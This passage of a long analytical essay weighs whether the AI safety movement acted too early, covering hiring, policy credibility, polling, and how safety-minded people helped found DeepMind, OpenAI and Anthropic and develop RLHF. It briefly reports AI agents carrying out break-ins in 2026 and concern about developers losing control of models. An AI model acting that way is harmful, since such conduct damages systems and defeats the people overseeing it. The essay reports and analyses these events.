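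AI could make up for a shortage of junior staff more easily than a shortage of senior staff. Some AI company teams told MATS that their way of working had completely changed within three years, and that AI agents now built entire features. Experienced engineers noticed when an agent's code was badly designed, but juniors often accepted it and someone had to rewrite it later. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work within two to five years. Someone who starts training in 2027 may therefore be learning a job that is about to disappear, while someone who started in 2020 may have become senior in time to direct these agents.

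### When early recruits learn the wrong things

Training people early is less valuable if they learn the wrong things. In 2014, roughly half the field was working on MIRI's technical research. AI Impacts noted that this research put little emphasis on deep learning (the use of large neural networks), which soon came to dominate AI. A student who had mastered only MIRI's research would have needed a lot of retraining by 2020.

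Many early recruits changed direction, and some had no specialised safety training to unlearn. Amanda Askell, then a doctoral student in philosophy, and Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal, attended a 2015 effective altruism conference where AI risk was a dominant subject. Neither was yet working full-time on AI safety. Askell later led the work on Claude's character at Anthropic, and Shlegeris helped found Redwood Research. These are well-known successes, so they show that people can adapt but not how often they do.

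Beliefs may be harder to correct than methods, because organisations pass them on through hiring. When judging candidates, the people MATS interviewed most trusted their own experience of working with the person and strong recommendations from colleagues they respected. This is a sensible way to avoid bad hires when supervision is scarce, but it also favours people who think like existing staff. If the founders are wrong about which risks matter, twenty years of hiring by recommendation could produce a large field that shares their mistake.

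Ord worried instead that a movement growing too fast might lose its original values or collapse. If nobody leaves, a fifth of the members of a field growing 25% a year have been there for less than a year. The share is 29% at 40% growth and half in a field that doubles every year. A field that starts late and tries to catch up therefore runs more of this risk, and has fewer experienced people to correct the newcomers. Starting early lets a field reach the same size with slower growth.

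Kidd, who co-directs MATS, wrote that since summer 2022 the programme had tried to get as many people working in parallel as was prudent given the mentors and talent available. He thought more careful serial research would make sense if timelines were long.

The field has also survived the loss of its early institutions. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and by then MIRI was focusing mainly on policy and communications. Several of their researchers had moved to Google DeepMind and OpenAI years earlier, taking their training with them.

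## Credibility with governments and the public

Trained researchers and working tools influence policy only if officials will listen to the people who offer them. A group's policy credibility depends on three things:

- a record of warnings that turned out to be right
- relationships with officials and drafted proposals, ready for when attention arrives
- trust in the group's motives

A group can gain one source of credibility while losing another. People who warned about AI early and then founded an AI company may have an excellent record and good contacts in government, but many listeners will suspect them of warning for profit.

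### A record of correct warnings

Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, attended the same 2015 conference as Askell and Shlegeris. He knew effective altruism, the movement behind the conference, mainly for its donations to global health charities. AI risk dominated the event, and he left fearing that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting the movement from the world's poorest people. He said so in an article that soon gathered thousands of shares on social media, according to *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*. At first, the early warning lowered his opinion of the people who gave it, and probably many readers' opinion too.

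Eleven years later, Matthews writes in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it is extremely obvious he was wrong. He had assumed that if the danger were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks such institutions are worse at prediction than he believed, or less interested in trying.

Matthews credits the people he met with seeing that AI might improve quickly and transform society, and with betting their careers on it. He also credits the wider community with good short-term forecasts. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford forecast AI's progress in 2025 very accurately, and mostly erred by greatly underestimating what AI companies would earn. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. When Matthews wrote, 2026 investment was on track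 to reach $650 billion to $700 billion.

Matthews does not claim that the early group was right about the dangers, which its members disagreed about in 2015 and still do. Accurate forecasts of AI's abilities are a good reason to take the same people's next such forecast seriously, but a much weaker reason to accept their estimates of the chance of a takeover. Matthews is also no longer an outsider, since he works for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of AI safety. He cites the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as a case where this sort of speculation went badly wrong, and a journalist in 2015 had no easy way to tell which group would turn out to be right.

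### Contacts and proposals

On 25 June 2025 Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who runs government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, testified to the House committee on competition with China. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* records how members responded. Jill Tokuda told Beall his testimony had made clear that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats, and asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems. Dusty Johnson suspected the hearing had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office, reports that Beall also spoke at a lawmakers' roundtable in 2026, where Representative Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might be engineering humanity's destruction.

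Defenders of early action have this sort of influence in mind, but there is little sign that work done before ChatGPT produced it. The official transcript (US Congress, 2025) shows the influence of concern about competition with China. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, explained artificial general intelligence with a clip from *The Matrix*, then warned that China was trying to dominate it. Beall's years at the Pentagon probably did more to make members listen than a decade of essays about superintelligence. At the roundtable, he warned that Congress risked losing the country's competitive edge, an argument that officials would have understood without help from the AI safety movement.

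The British taskforce is better evidence that early work mattered, because one of its first partners was a team that existed before ChatGPT and later became METR. But that team was useful more for its expertise than for any relationships with ministers.

Campaigners can form relationships quickly once legislators are interested. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them backed its campaign on binding regulation, extinction risk and superintelligence. These are the campaign's own figures, and a politician risks little by supporting a statement. Still, ControlAI made these contacts long after ChatGPT's release, mostly starting with cold emails. Contacts made ten years earlier would have lost much of their value as officials changed jobs and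 legislators lost their seats.

Policy proposals are harder to produce on short notice than contacts with politicians. Someone who puts off meeting politicians can partly catch up with a year of emails, but may have nothing useful to send them if nobody has worked on designing a treaty. A contributor to the discussion in *Our current big stupid* observes that few people are seriously discussing what policy should look like if concern becomes much greater, because most AI governance work concentrates on ideas that are already politically acceptable. Lifland and his colleagues drafted their American proposals in a week in 2026, which is consistent with the field being unprepared.

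### Trust in motives

Premature warnings can make later ones easier to dismiss. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have since cited the episode to suggest that AI companies exaggerate dangers to make their products sound impressive.

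In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer paused. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known critique of language models, replied that the letter added to hype about imaginary powerful machines and ignored harms that companies were already causing. Elon Musk, one of the letter's best-known signatories, had incorporated his own AI company that month, which made it easy to question his motives.

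Yudkowsky went further in an essay a week later. He called for an international agreement to halt large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Even sympathetic readers have misremembered this. In a 2024 online discussion about the movement's mistakes, one participant recalled him raising the possibility of "nuking" data centres. Another replied that Yudkowsky had never recommended that, and a third complained that his essay implied that governments normally enforce treaties by threatening war.

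It is hard to show that the letter calling for a pause did lasting damage. Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 30% of Americans wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. The letter may have helped make this view respectable, or opinion may have moved without it, but the letter did not discredit the idea for long.

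The more specific charge of regulatory capture is that companies shape rules to suit themselves, usually by making them too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing this strategy through fear-mongering, and he has since made the same charge against Amodei's proposals for pacing AI development. Large companies generally find it easier than small ones to comply with complicated rules. But regulatory capture can't explain why people with nothing to sell had been giving similar warnings since before Anthropic existed. The charge has force because some of the people who gave early warnings now run, or own shares in, the companies that would benefit.

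The public worries about the dangers of AI despite distrusting the companies that build it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Many people must therefore believe the warning while distrusting the company leaders who are best known for giving it. Independent groups may keep their influence if they can show that they are independent, which is harder when their former colleagues work at Anthropic.

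### What insiders thought went wrong

*What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* (McLean, 2024) summarises interviews in which Euan McLean asked 17 people working on AI safety whether the community had made any big mistakes.

| Mistake | People who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
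| Contributing to the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | 5 |
| Pushing views that are too extreme or weird | 4 |
| Thinking too little for themselves | 4 |
| Being too close to the leading AI companies | 3 |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Underestimating public support and government policy | 3 |

The numbers are minimums because McLean did not raise every subject with every interviewee, and he warns that the group was not a representative sample. The interviewees also disagreed. One supported a pause. Four thought some voices were too extreme, but David Krueger thought people were too afraid of plain language such as "AI might take over".

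Two of the complaints are about delay. One is that for years most of the movement treated policy as a dead end and hoped that researchers would solve the problem by themselves. The other, from Ben Cottier, is that the community should have had coherent arguments and reasonable answers to objections ready for when AI risk became a mainstream subject. The movement could have done this preparation quietly in the 2010s, before any public campaign.

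Richard Ngo thought that the movement sought power too readily, by raising large sums, gaining influence in companies and governments, keeping information secret and recruiting high-school students, and that this had led many outsiders to mistrust it deeply. He recommended openness and competence as better ways to earn legitimacy. This is a problem for anyone who wants to build capacity early, because capacity-building looks much like power-seeking to outsiders.

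One reader of McLean's summary defended the movement's past neglect of policy. He suggested that its early members were so bad at politics that they would probably have failed and might have done harm, so the right time to start was when people with political skills began to join. This is a reasonable case for delaying lobbying, but a group that does no policy work gives politically skilled people little reason to join.

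### Whether political will is now the bottleneck

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs a French think tank on AI safety, argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that advocacy now does more good than additional research. He writes that "We already know enough to act", meaning that there is already enough strategic clarity for basic measures. He cites a rating by SaferAI in which the highest-scoring company, Anthropic, gets 35%, while a company that adopted every good practice now used in the industry would get 59%. The gap supports his point that companies are neglecting measures they already know about, but a score of 59% would still leave a good deal for researchers to work out.

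He blames the neglect on policymakers' beliefs. An official must first learn that serious people see a big problem, then come to believe in it, then push for action, and finally keep pushing even when doing so hurts or isolates them. By his count, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, and roughly three have reached the last stage. He says the number of members discussing the subject has doubled about every 5.5 months. But the number rose from "a handful" in early 2023 to 40 in mid-2026, which implies that it doubled about once a year.

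*What Washington Says About AGI* counts more strictly and finds roughly 20 members of Congress who take artificial general intelligence seriously. They include Republicans and Democrats, and they don't all want the same thing. Representatives Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, for example, discuss only the danger of losing an AI race to China. Persuading a legislator that AI will soon be extremely powerful may therefore add a vote for speeding up its development.

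Segerie also searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Searching for exact words is a crude measure, since a submission can describe loss of control without using these terms, but the difference is large. He attributes it partly to a shortage of advocates, as American AI safety groups employ about 3.6 policy researchers for every advocate, and partly to organisations that discuss extinction in private but leave it out of their public documents. Flynn's critic had warned in 2017 that others would take the places that strategists left empty. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society.

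Segerie acknowledges a conflict of interest, because his think tank does the work he wants donors to fund. He cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the best methods of persuasion known, shifted voters' attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that officials need to hear the same message many times from different people, which would make starting late a disadvantage. A sceptic could conclude from the same research that advocacy achieves very little. ControlAI's results suggest that legislators are easier to persuade than voters, at least when the request is to sign a statement.

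Events soon after he wrote suggest that political will can rise quickly without much advocacy. His essay appeared in early July 2026, and OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins later that month. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that by September, lawmakers of both parties were floating proposals amid growing concern that developers were losing control of their models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Senator Sanders justified a permanent ban on superintelligence by pointing to what the heads of AI companies acknowledged. Congress had moved further in response to that summer's bad news than it had in three years of briefings, but verification tools were still years from deployment.

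Segerie answers that a crisis draws attention only to the danger people can already see. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in April, the officials he met worried only about cyberattacks. This is a good reason to prepare explanations and proposals before a crisis, but it weakens his argument against research, because somebody has to work out what to propose.

### Where public concern came from

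The timing of the rise in public concern points to AI itself more than to its critics. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives the share of American adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when millions of people first used ChatGPT. The open letter appeared in the same period, so timing alone can't separate their effects. But AI safety groups grew and campaigned much more after 2023, and the level of concern barely changed. If advocacy had been the main cause, concern should have kept rising.

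People's reasons for worrying also differ from the advocates'. In a poll reported by RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that, for the first time, a majority of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, and its analysis concentrates on jobs. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves.

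Concern about losing control of AI is widespread when pollsters ask about it directly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Advocates may deserve more credit for this concern. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. The poll followed public warnings from industry figures, some of whom had been part of the early AI safety movement. But films had made the idea familiar decades earlier, and the summer's news had just made it look plausible.

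If public concern mostly follows AI's progress, delaying public campaigns does less harm than advocates tend to assume, because people would have become worried without them. But that worry alone would not have led people to support a particular policy. A voter worried about electricity bills, for example, wants fewer data centres, which is very different from wanting outside evaluators inside AI companies.

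### Being right decades early

In 1951 Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. If he was right, his warning came at least 75 years early, and it gave nobody credibility with governments. A group gains credibility from an early warning only if it still exists when the evidence arrives and officials remember who gave the warning.

Whether a group loses credibility during the wait depends heavily on how soon it said the danger would come. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that the group understands AI. If it does, an event that plainly supports its warning has a 5% chance of happening each year. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.5%. After ten years without such an event, the official should lower their estimate to 39%. If the event then happens, they should raise it to 86%. Now suppose the group had said the danger was close, implying a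 20% chance each year instead of 5%. The official's estimate should then fall to 10% after ten years without the event, and rise to 82% if it happens.

With these invented numbers, both groups end up well trusted, but the one that named an early date is largely ignored for years. It may most need officials to fund research or start designing institutions during those years. By the time events restore its reputation, everyone else can see the danger too. Real officials are less forgiving than the calculation assumes, and few will look up what a group said ten years ago. Segerie suggests that safety groups publicly state which specific developments they expect, so that they can point to the prediction afterwards.

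An early warning also reaches several audiences. The 2015 conference that put Matthews off also brought together people who later did important safety work. A few such recruits may be worth more to a young field than a journalist's good opinion, especially if he later changes his mind.

A group can also keep an early warning private, as the physicist Leo Szilard did. In 1933 he realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, and henryaj's *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* recounts that he urged colleagues not to spread the idea. He pressed the US government to act only when he feared a German bomb. Officials still listened in 1939, after his years of silence, when he helped to draft the letter from Albert Einstein that led President Roosevelt to set up a committee on uranium. In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless the country had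 first refused publicly stated terms of surrender, but the petition never reached President Truman.

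## The harms attributed to acting early

Szilard's warning in 1939 helped start the bomb programme that he later tried to restrain. Critics accuse the AI safety movement of similarly increasing the danger it set out to reduce. They point to a handful of decisions made since 2000, most of which are documented in emails, grant records, papers or memoirs.

### The charge

Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, makes the broadest claim that acting early caused harm. He argues that the movement inspired entrepreneurs to build superintelligent AI by persuading people that it was possible and immensely powerful. The movement also supplied them with money and introductions, and from 2015 to 2022 its leaders let AI companies recruit at effective altruism conferences. He compares the movement to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to new coal plants.

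He also says that people foresaw this. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, one of them the head of MIRI, whether raising awareness might inspire others to speed up the research they feared. By his account, both knew the argument and found it entirely plausible, but neither gave a reason to think the benefits would outweigh the harm.

Ngo's charge is narrower, and he saw more of the events himself, since he joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?* he argues that researchers who said they were working on alignment did much of the work that turned language models into products at all three leading companies. The community's plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities (what AI systems can do). Ngo calls its habit of producing the opposite of its stated goals "pessimization".

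Both critics hold the movement to its own standard and conclude that nobody should trust it with more power. Their case doesn't depend on faster AI being bad for the world, so someone could accept all their facts and still be glad that AI arrived sooner. Landau-Taylor treats AI as a beneficial technology that activists want to cripple, and Ngo says he can't judge reliably whether the acceleration did harm.

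Wei Dai criticizes the Singularity Institute's early plan to build safe AI itself. He doubted that a small, secretive team could check its own proofs. He also objected that the team would have to settle deep philosophical questions on everyone's behalf, perhaps with only one philosopher, and asked Yudkowsky who would catch that philosopher's mistakes. He points out that even in cryptography, experts have published security proofs in which other experts found flaws years later. Dai also believes the plan made it harder for people who wanted a pause to get attention. One reader thought this possible but asked for examples.

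The plan was real, though less definite than "MIRI will build it". In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching an unrelated AI project just before disaster and handing over results that would make its system safe. He thought the builders would need to have worked with far more concern from the start, but added that the work did not have to happen in MIRI's basement.

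### DeepMind

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, reportedly got the idea of artificial general intelligence from a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Yudkowsky then wanted to reach superhuman AI as fast as possible because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. He gave up that view around 2003. If the talk did help start DeepMind, it is an example of the harm done by promoting AI without considering safety, so it doesn't support delaying safety work.

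The introduction to investors is a stronger link. In 2010, at an event that the Singularity Institute hosted with the investor Peter Thiel, Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to Legg and Demis Hassabis. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Thiel for his book *The Infinity Machine*, writes that the endorsement mattered a lot to Thiel, because he had known Yudkowsky for years and this was the first company Yudkowsky had recommended. Thiel's firm invested, although Mallaby gives most of the credit to Thiel's partner Luke Nosek. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, also invested early.

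These accounts show that the introduction happened and that it helped, but the claim that DeepMind would have failed without it is an inference. Few investors took general AI seriously in 2010, so the early money was probably hard to replace. But Google bought the company in 2014 and gave it far more money than its first backers could have. Google was also building its own deep-learning group, and neural networks had just begun to beat every rival method at recognising images.

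Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the Institute's publicity probably did more to speed up the race than its plan to build AI did. He doubts Hassabis founded DeepMind to beat the Institute to superintelligence. He thinks Hassabis more likely expected the Institute to fail at building anything powerful, and DeepMind's technical approach was quite different. Byrnes still leans towards defending the publicity, because he thinks people whose lives are at risk should be told by default.

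That defence applies to talks and essays but not to recommending a company to an investor, because such a recommendation doesn't warn anyone. Dai looked for Yudkowsky's reasons for making the introduction and could not find them.

Legg, a DeepMind founder who worried about AI, had mixed success in steering the company. He set up a safety team, but when Ngo arrived in 2018, Hassabis held almost all the executive power and Legg seemed somewhat sidelined. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff recalls that the company coached researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism, and that it took months of internal lobbying to relax this policy. The former staff member blames middle managers for it, and says that matters steadily improved as the subject became respectable and more senior safety researchers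 joined.

### OpenAI

In 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he thought almost nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google already owned DeepMind by then, so DeepMind had become a reason to found OpenAI. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes Ngo's name for this kind of reasoning, "jumping down the slippery slope". People contribute a great deal to an outcome after deciding that it is inevitable and that their own contribution therefore hardly matters.

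Landau-Taylor traces OpenAI to a conference that the Future of Life Institute held at the start of 2015. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety there, and both helped found OpenAI within the year. The sequence suggests a link, but thousands of people signed that letter and very few started an AI company. Altman gave better evidence in 2023, when he wrote that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI and had done more than anyone to accelerate general AI, though Altman was needling a critic and had a motive to exaggerate.

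How much the movement's warnings contributed to OpenAI's founding depends on whether the founders meant what they said about safety. Ngo once attributed the founding to Silicon Valley's love of quick action, but he now thinks that explanation is far too charitable and attributes it to a desire for power. If he is right, the safety arguments were partly a justification for something ambitious people wanted to do anyway, and the warnings played a smaller role in the founding. They would still have helped the company recruit people who cared about safety.

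OpenAI's founders also knew the main objection to their plan almost immediately. In December 2015, Scott Alexander argued that making powerful AI open to everyone would be dangerous. Documents from Musk's lawsuit against Altman include an exchange from early 2016 in which Hassabis raised that essay with Musk. Sutskever commented that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI.

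Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, more than a year after OpenAI was founded, so the grant can't have caused its creation. The grant still mattered more than the donors probably expected. It equaled 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, but more than a fifth of the roughly $133 million they reportedly gave. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million the same year. Ngo attributes the difference to Open Philanthropy's deference to prestige. He also argues that OpenAI's authority on safety came largely from the safety-minded people who agreed to be associated with it.

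In return, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, got a seat on OpenAI's board. The funder disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano, both of whom worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. This was a serious conflict of interest despite the disclosure. Helen Toner later took over Karnofsky's seat and was on the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023. The seat carried a vote, but the staff and investors who wanted Altman back had more leverage than the board, and he returned within days.

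### Training from human feedback

The most technical part of the charge concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the basic method for deep learning in 2017. It was meant for goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, and it has three steps:

1. An AI system produces two attempts at a task, and a person picks the better one. This happens many times.
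2. A second model learns to predict which attempt people will prefer, and so can score new ones.
3. The first system trains to raise its score.

The first experiments used simulated robots and simple games. Researchers at OpenAI then applied the method to language models, first on small writing tasks and then on summaries. In early 2022, they used it to train InstructGPT to follow instructions in general. ChatGPT followed in November 2022.

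WebGPT, a 2021 system that could look up answers online, was another predecessor of ChatGPT. Ngo remembers John Schulman, who led the work, presenting it as an alignment project, arguing that a model that could check facts would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined. One member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because WebGPT already used a question-and-answer format and human feedback.

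The underlying models did not begin as safety research. Alec Radford and Sutskever were mainly responsible for the first GPT. But Dario Amodei, then a leader of OpenAI's safety work, pushed to make its successors much larger. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model capable of a meaningful conversation about human values. Mallaby lists Christiano among those who favoured this scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported it, so accounts of who did may be unreliable.

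The same ideas reached DeepMind when Geoffrey Irving moved there from OpenAI. According to Mallaby, Irving told his new colleagues that they needed to get better at language models. In 2020 he helped start DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Hassabis had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but he concluded that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

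#### Christiano's defence

Christiano assessed his own part in this in 2023. He argued, among other things, that human feedback was a first step towards scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check directly. One method researchers had proposed was to have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Samuel Marks, who worked on the hidden-goal audit and now leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, agrees that human feedback should come first. Unless researchers had already tried plain human feedback, they couldn't tell whether debate had helped, even if it seemed to succeed.

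Ngo answers that the next step hardly ever came. He knows of only two principled attempts at scalable oversight at OpenAI, and neither got far. This is a persuasive criticism of what OpenAI chose to fund, but it doesn't show that Christiano was wrong to start with the simplest method in 2017.

Christiano also thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo counters with OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. He assumes the larger model had already been trained on good examples. But OpenAI's headline comparison was with ordinary GPT-3, so it measured the combined benefit of examples and human feedback. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, adds that the result probably overstates InstructGPT's advantage, because the model was trained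 on the preferences of the same sort of people who then judged it.

Google's experience supports Christiano. By early 2022 its researchers had built LaMDA, a chatbot that learned from human-written and human-rated examples without reinforcement learning. It was fluent enough that one Google engineer publicly claimed it was sentient. Google had also invented the transformer, the type of network that all these systems use. Others would therefore have produced something like the technology behind ChatGPT at about the same time.

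A release like ChatGPT's was less likely to have happened anyway. Google had kept LaMDA from the general public, and Anthropic had held back an early version of Claude. Ngo expects that ChatGPT's makers told themselves someone else would launch a chatbot if they didn't. He points out that the most likely group to do so was other researchers who also said they were motivated by alignment and were using the same excuse. When everyone in a small community reasons this way, the community can cause the outcome even if each member is right about what the others would do.

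#### The overhang argument

Christiano's remaining argument was about "overhangs", or stocks of easy improvements that nobody has yet made. If careful people leave these improvements alone, he argued, somebody will later make them all at once and AI will advance in a dangerous jump. For the same reason, he preferred that the first transformative system cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion. If the first system is cheap, developers can quickly spend ten times as much on a stronger one.

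Almost anyone can use this argument to justify what they are already doing. People who improve algorithms can assume that a shortage of chips will slow things down later, and people who raise money can assume that slow progress on algorithms will. Altman told Ngo in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the overhang in computing power. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase computing power.

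Later events have weakened the argument. According to a figure Ngo cites, investment in AI made up 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, so early progress attracted money instead of using up the room for later progress. Even Marks, who accepts most of Christiano's defence, now finds the overhang arguments bad or half-baked. Researchers already had reason to be suspicious of them in 2020, because they supported what an ambitious researcher would have wanted to do anyway.

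### Whether capabilities were simply easier

One can reply to Ngo by accepting much of his history but denying that it reveals a mistake. On this view, making AI more capable was much easier than making it safe, especially while models were weak, and drawing attention to powerful AI was bound to tempt some people to build it. Any serious alignment effort might therefore have advanced capabilities more than safety. Critics would have to show that another feasible approach would have produced more safety relative to capabilities.

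Marks argues that many of the faults that annoy customers, such as a model ignoring instructions or making things up, are also alignment problems, so progress on alignment will nearly always make AI easier to sell. He adds that today's AI could be in a worse state. Models that could cause a lot of havoc mostly don't, they write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, and they are of some use on tasks that no program can score. He gives alignment research part of the credit. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of that to luck.

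The reply works better for research than for strategy. If capabilities are easier to advance, someone choosing between two safety projects should prefer the one with less commercial value, and researchers were able to do this. Janus, an independent researcher, knew more than a year before most people that models solve problems better when told to write out their steps. According to Ngo, she did not publicise this widely because she worried about speeding up AI. In early 2023 Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague discussed similar ways to get better results from language models, but wrote none of them up and went back to theory.

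Kulveit says this restraint made it hard for his group to keep people and raise money. The group also got almost no credit, because nobody notices when someone decides not to write a paper. A group that had pursued the same ideas might well have become rich and famous. So restraint was possible, but the people who practised it tended to lose influence to those who didn't.

### Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first round of investment. Soon afterwards, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's largest donors and later went to prison for fraud. The movement's role is clearer at Anthropic than at DeepMind or OpenAI, because people worried about AI founded the company, provided its early money and set its stated purpose.

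Anthropic's first paper describes a general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo objects that no such assistant existed yet, so the company was inventing one in order to have something to align. He also thinks Amodei helped create the problem Anthropic says it is solving, because Amodei's work at OpenAI did so much to start the AI race. But he credits the company for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT.

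Anthropic's defenders say its safety work outweighs its contribution to the race. If a less careful company would otherwise have taken its place, the world has gained the interpretability research and audits described earlier, along with a leading developer willing to call for outside evaluators and a slower pace. On this view, the founders also put people who take the danger seriously where decisions are made.

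One participant in the discussion of Ngo's retrospective compares Anthropic with a world where the same people had refused to work on capabilities and had founded more independent research groups and evaluators. He expects that alignment would be further along in that world at any given level of AI. He guesses that 90% of Anthropic's staff work on capabilities, so the case for founding the company now depends heavily on what it will do with its influence later, a different bet from the one its founders seemed to be making in 2021.

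In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. Some were safety researchers and others want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to agree on what a safe company would do. The signatures are therefore weaker evidence than the dropped commitment, which bears directly on the defenders' argument that Anthropic's readiness to stop justifies its racing. That argument requires the company to remain ready to stop even under competition.

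Ngo suggests that Amodei could easily have said publicly at the start that Anthropic would not push the frontier of capabilities, and on what grounds he might change his mind. Outsiders and staff could then have held him to it. As it was, Ngo writes, nobody at Anthropic publicly resigned when the company began to push the frontier. Marks, who works at the company, tells people who want to improve the world that speeding up their favourite AI developer is very unlikely to be their best option. He recommends evaluators, government institutes, independent research groups or a company's safety team.

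### How soon powerful AI seemed

In January 2025, Landau-Taylor also claimed that there was no reason to think superintelligence was coming soon. He thought that people who gave dates were relying on vibes and intuitions, and that no one had ever predicted a technological breakthrough that way.

Superintelligence had not arrived by December 2026, so nobody has proved him wrong about the date. But he was wrong to say there was no reason to expect it soon, because AI then advanced faster than most of the forecasts Todd scored had predicted.

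The progress he did not expect makes his complaint about acceleration more serious. Bringing powerful AI forward by a few years would do little harm if it were a century away, because safety researchers would still have plenty of time, but with the deadline close, those years are a large part of what remains. However, he also wrote that if he believed general AI was coming in the near future, he would want it sooner, before American institutions decayed further, which implies that he should now welcome the acceleration he attributes to the movement.

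He also predicted that if activists convinced the US government that AI was important, it would take over the research for military purposes. So far, the leading models come from private companies, and lawmakers alarmed by the incidents of 2026 have mostly proposed restrictions. That could change quickly in a contest with China.

### What more study would have changed

Acting before the strategy was clear caused a harm only if people lacked knowledge that they could have gained by waiting and would have acted on. Few of the decisions above meet all three conditions.

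| Decision | Objection people could already have raised | What became clear only later |
|---|---|---|
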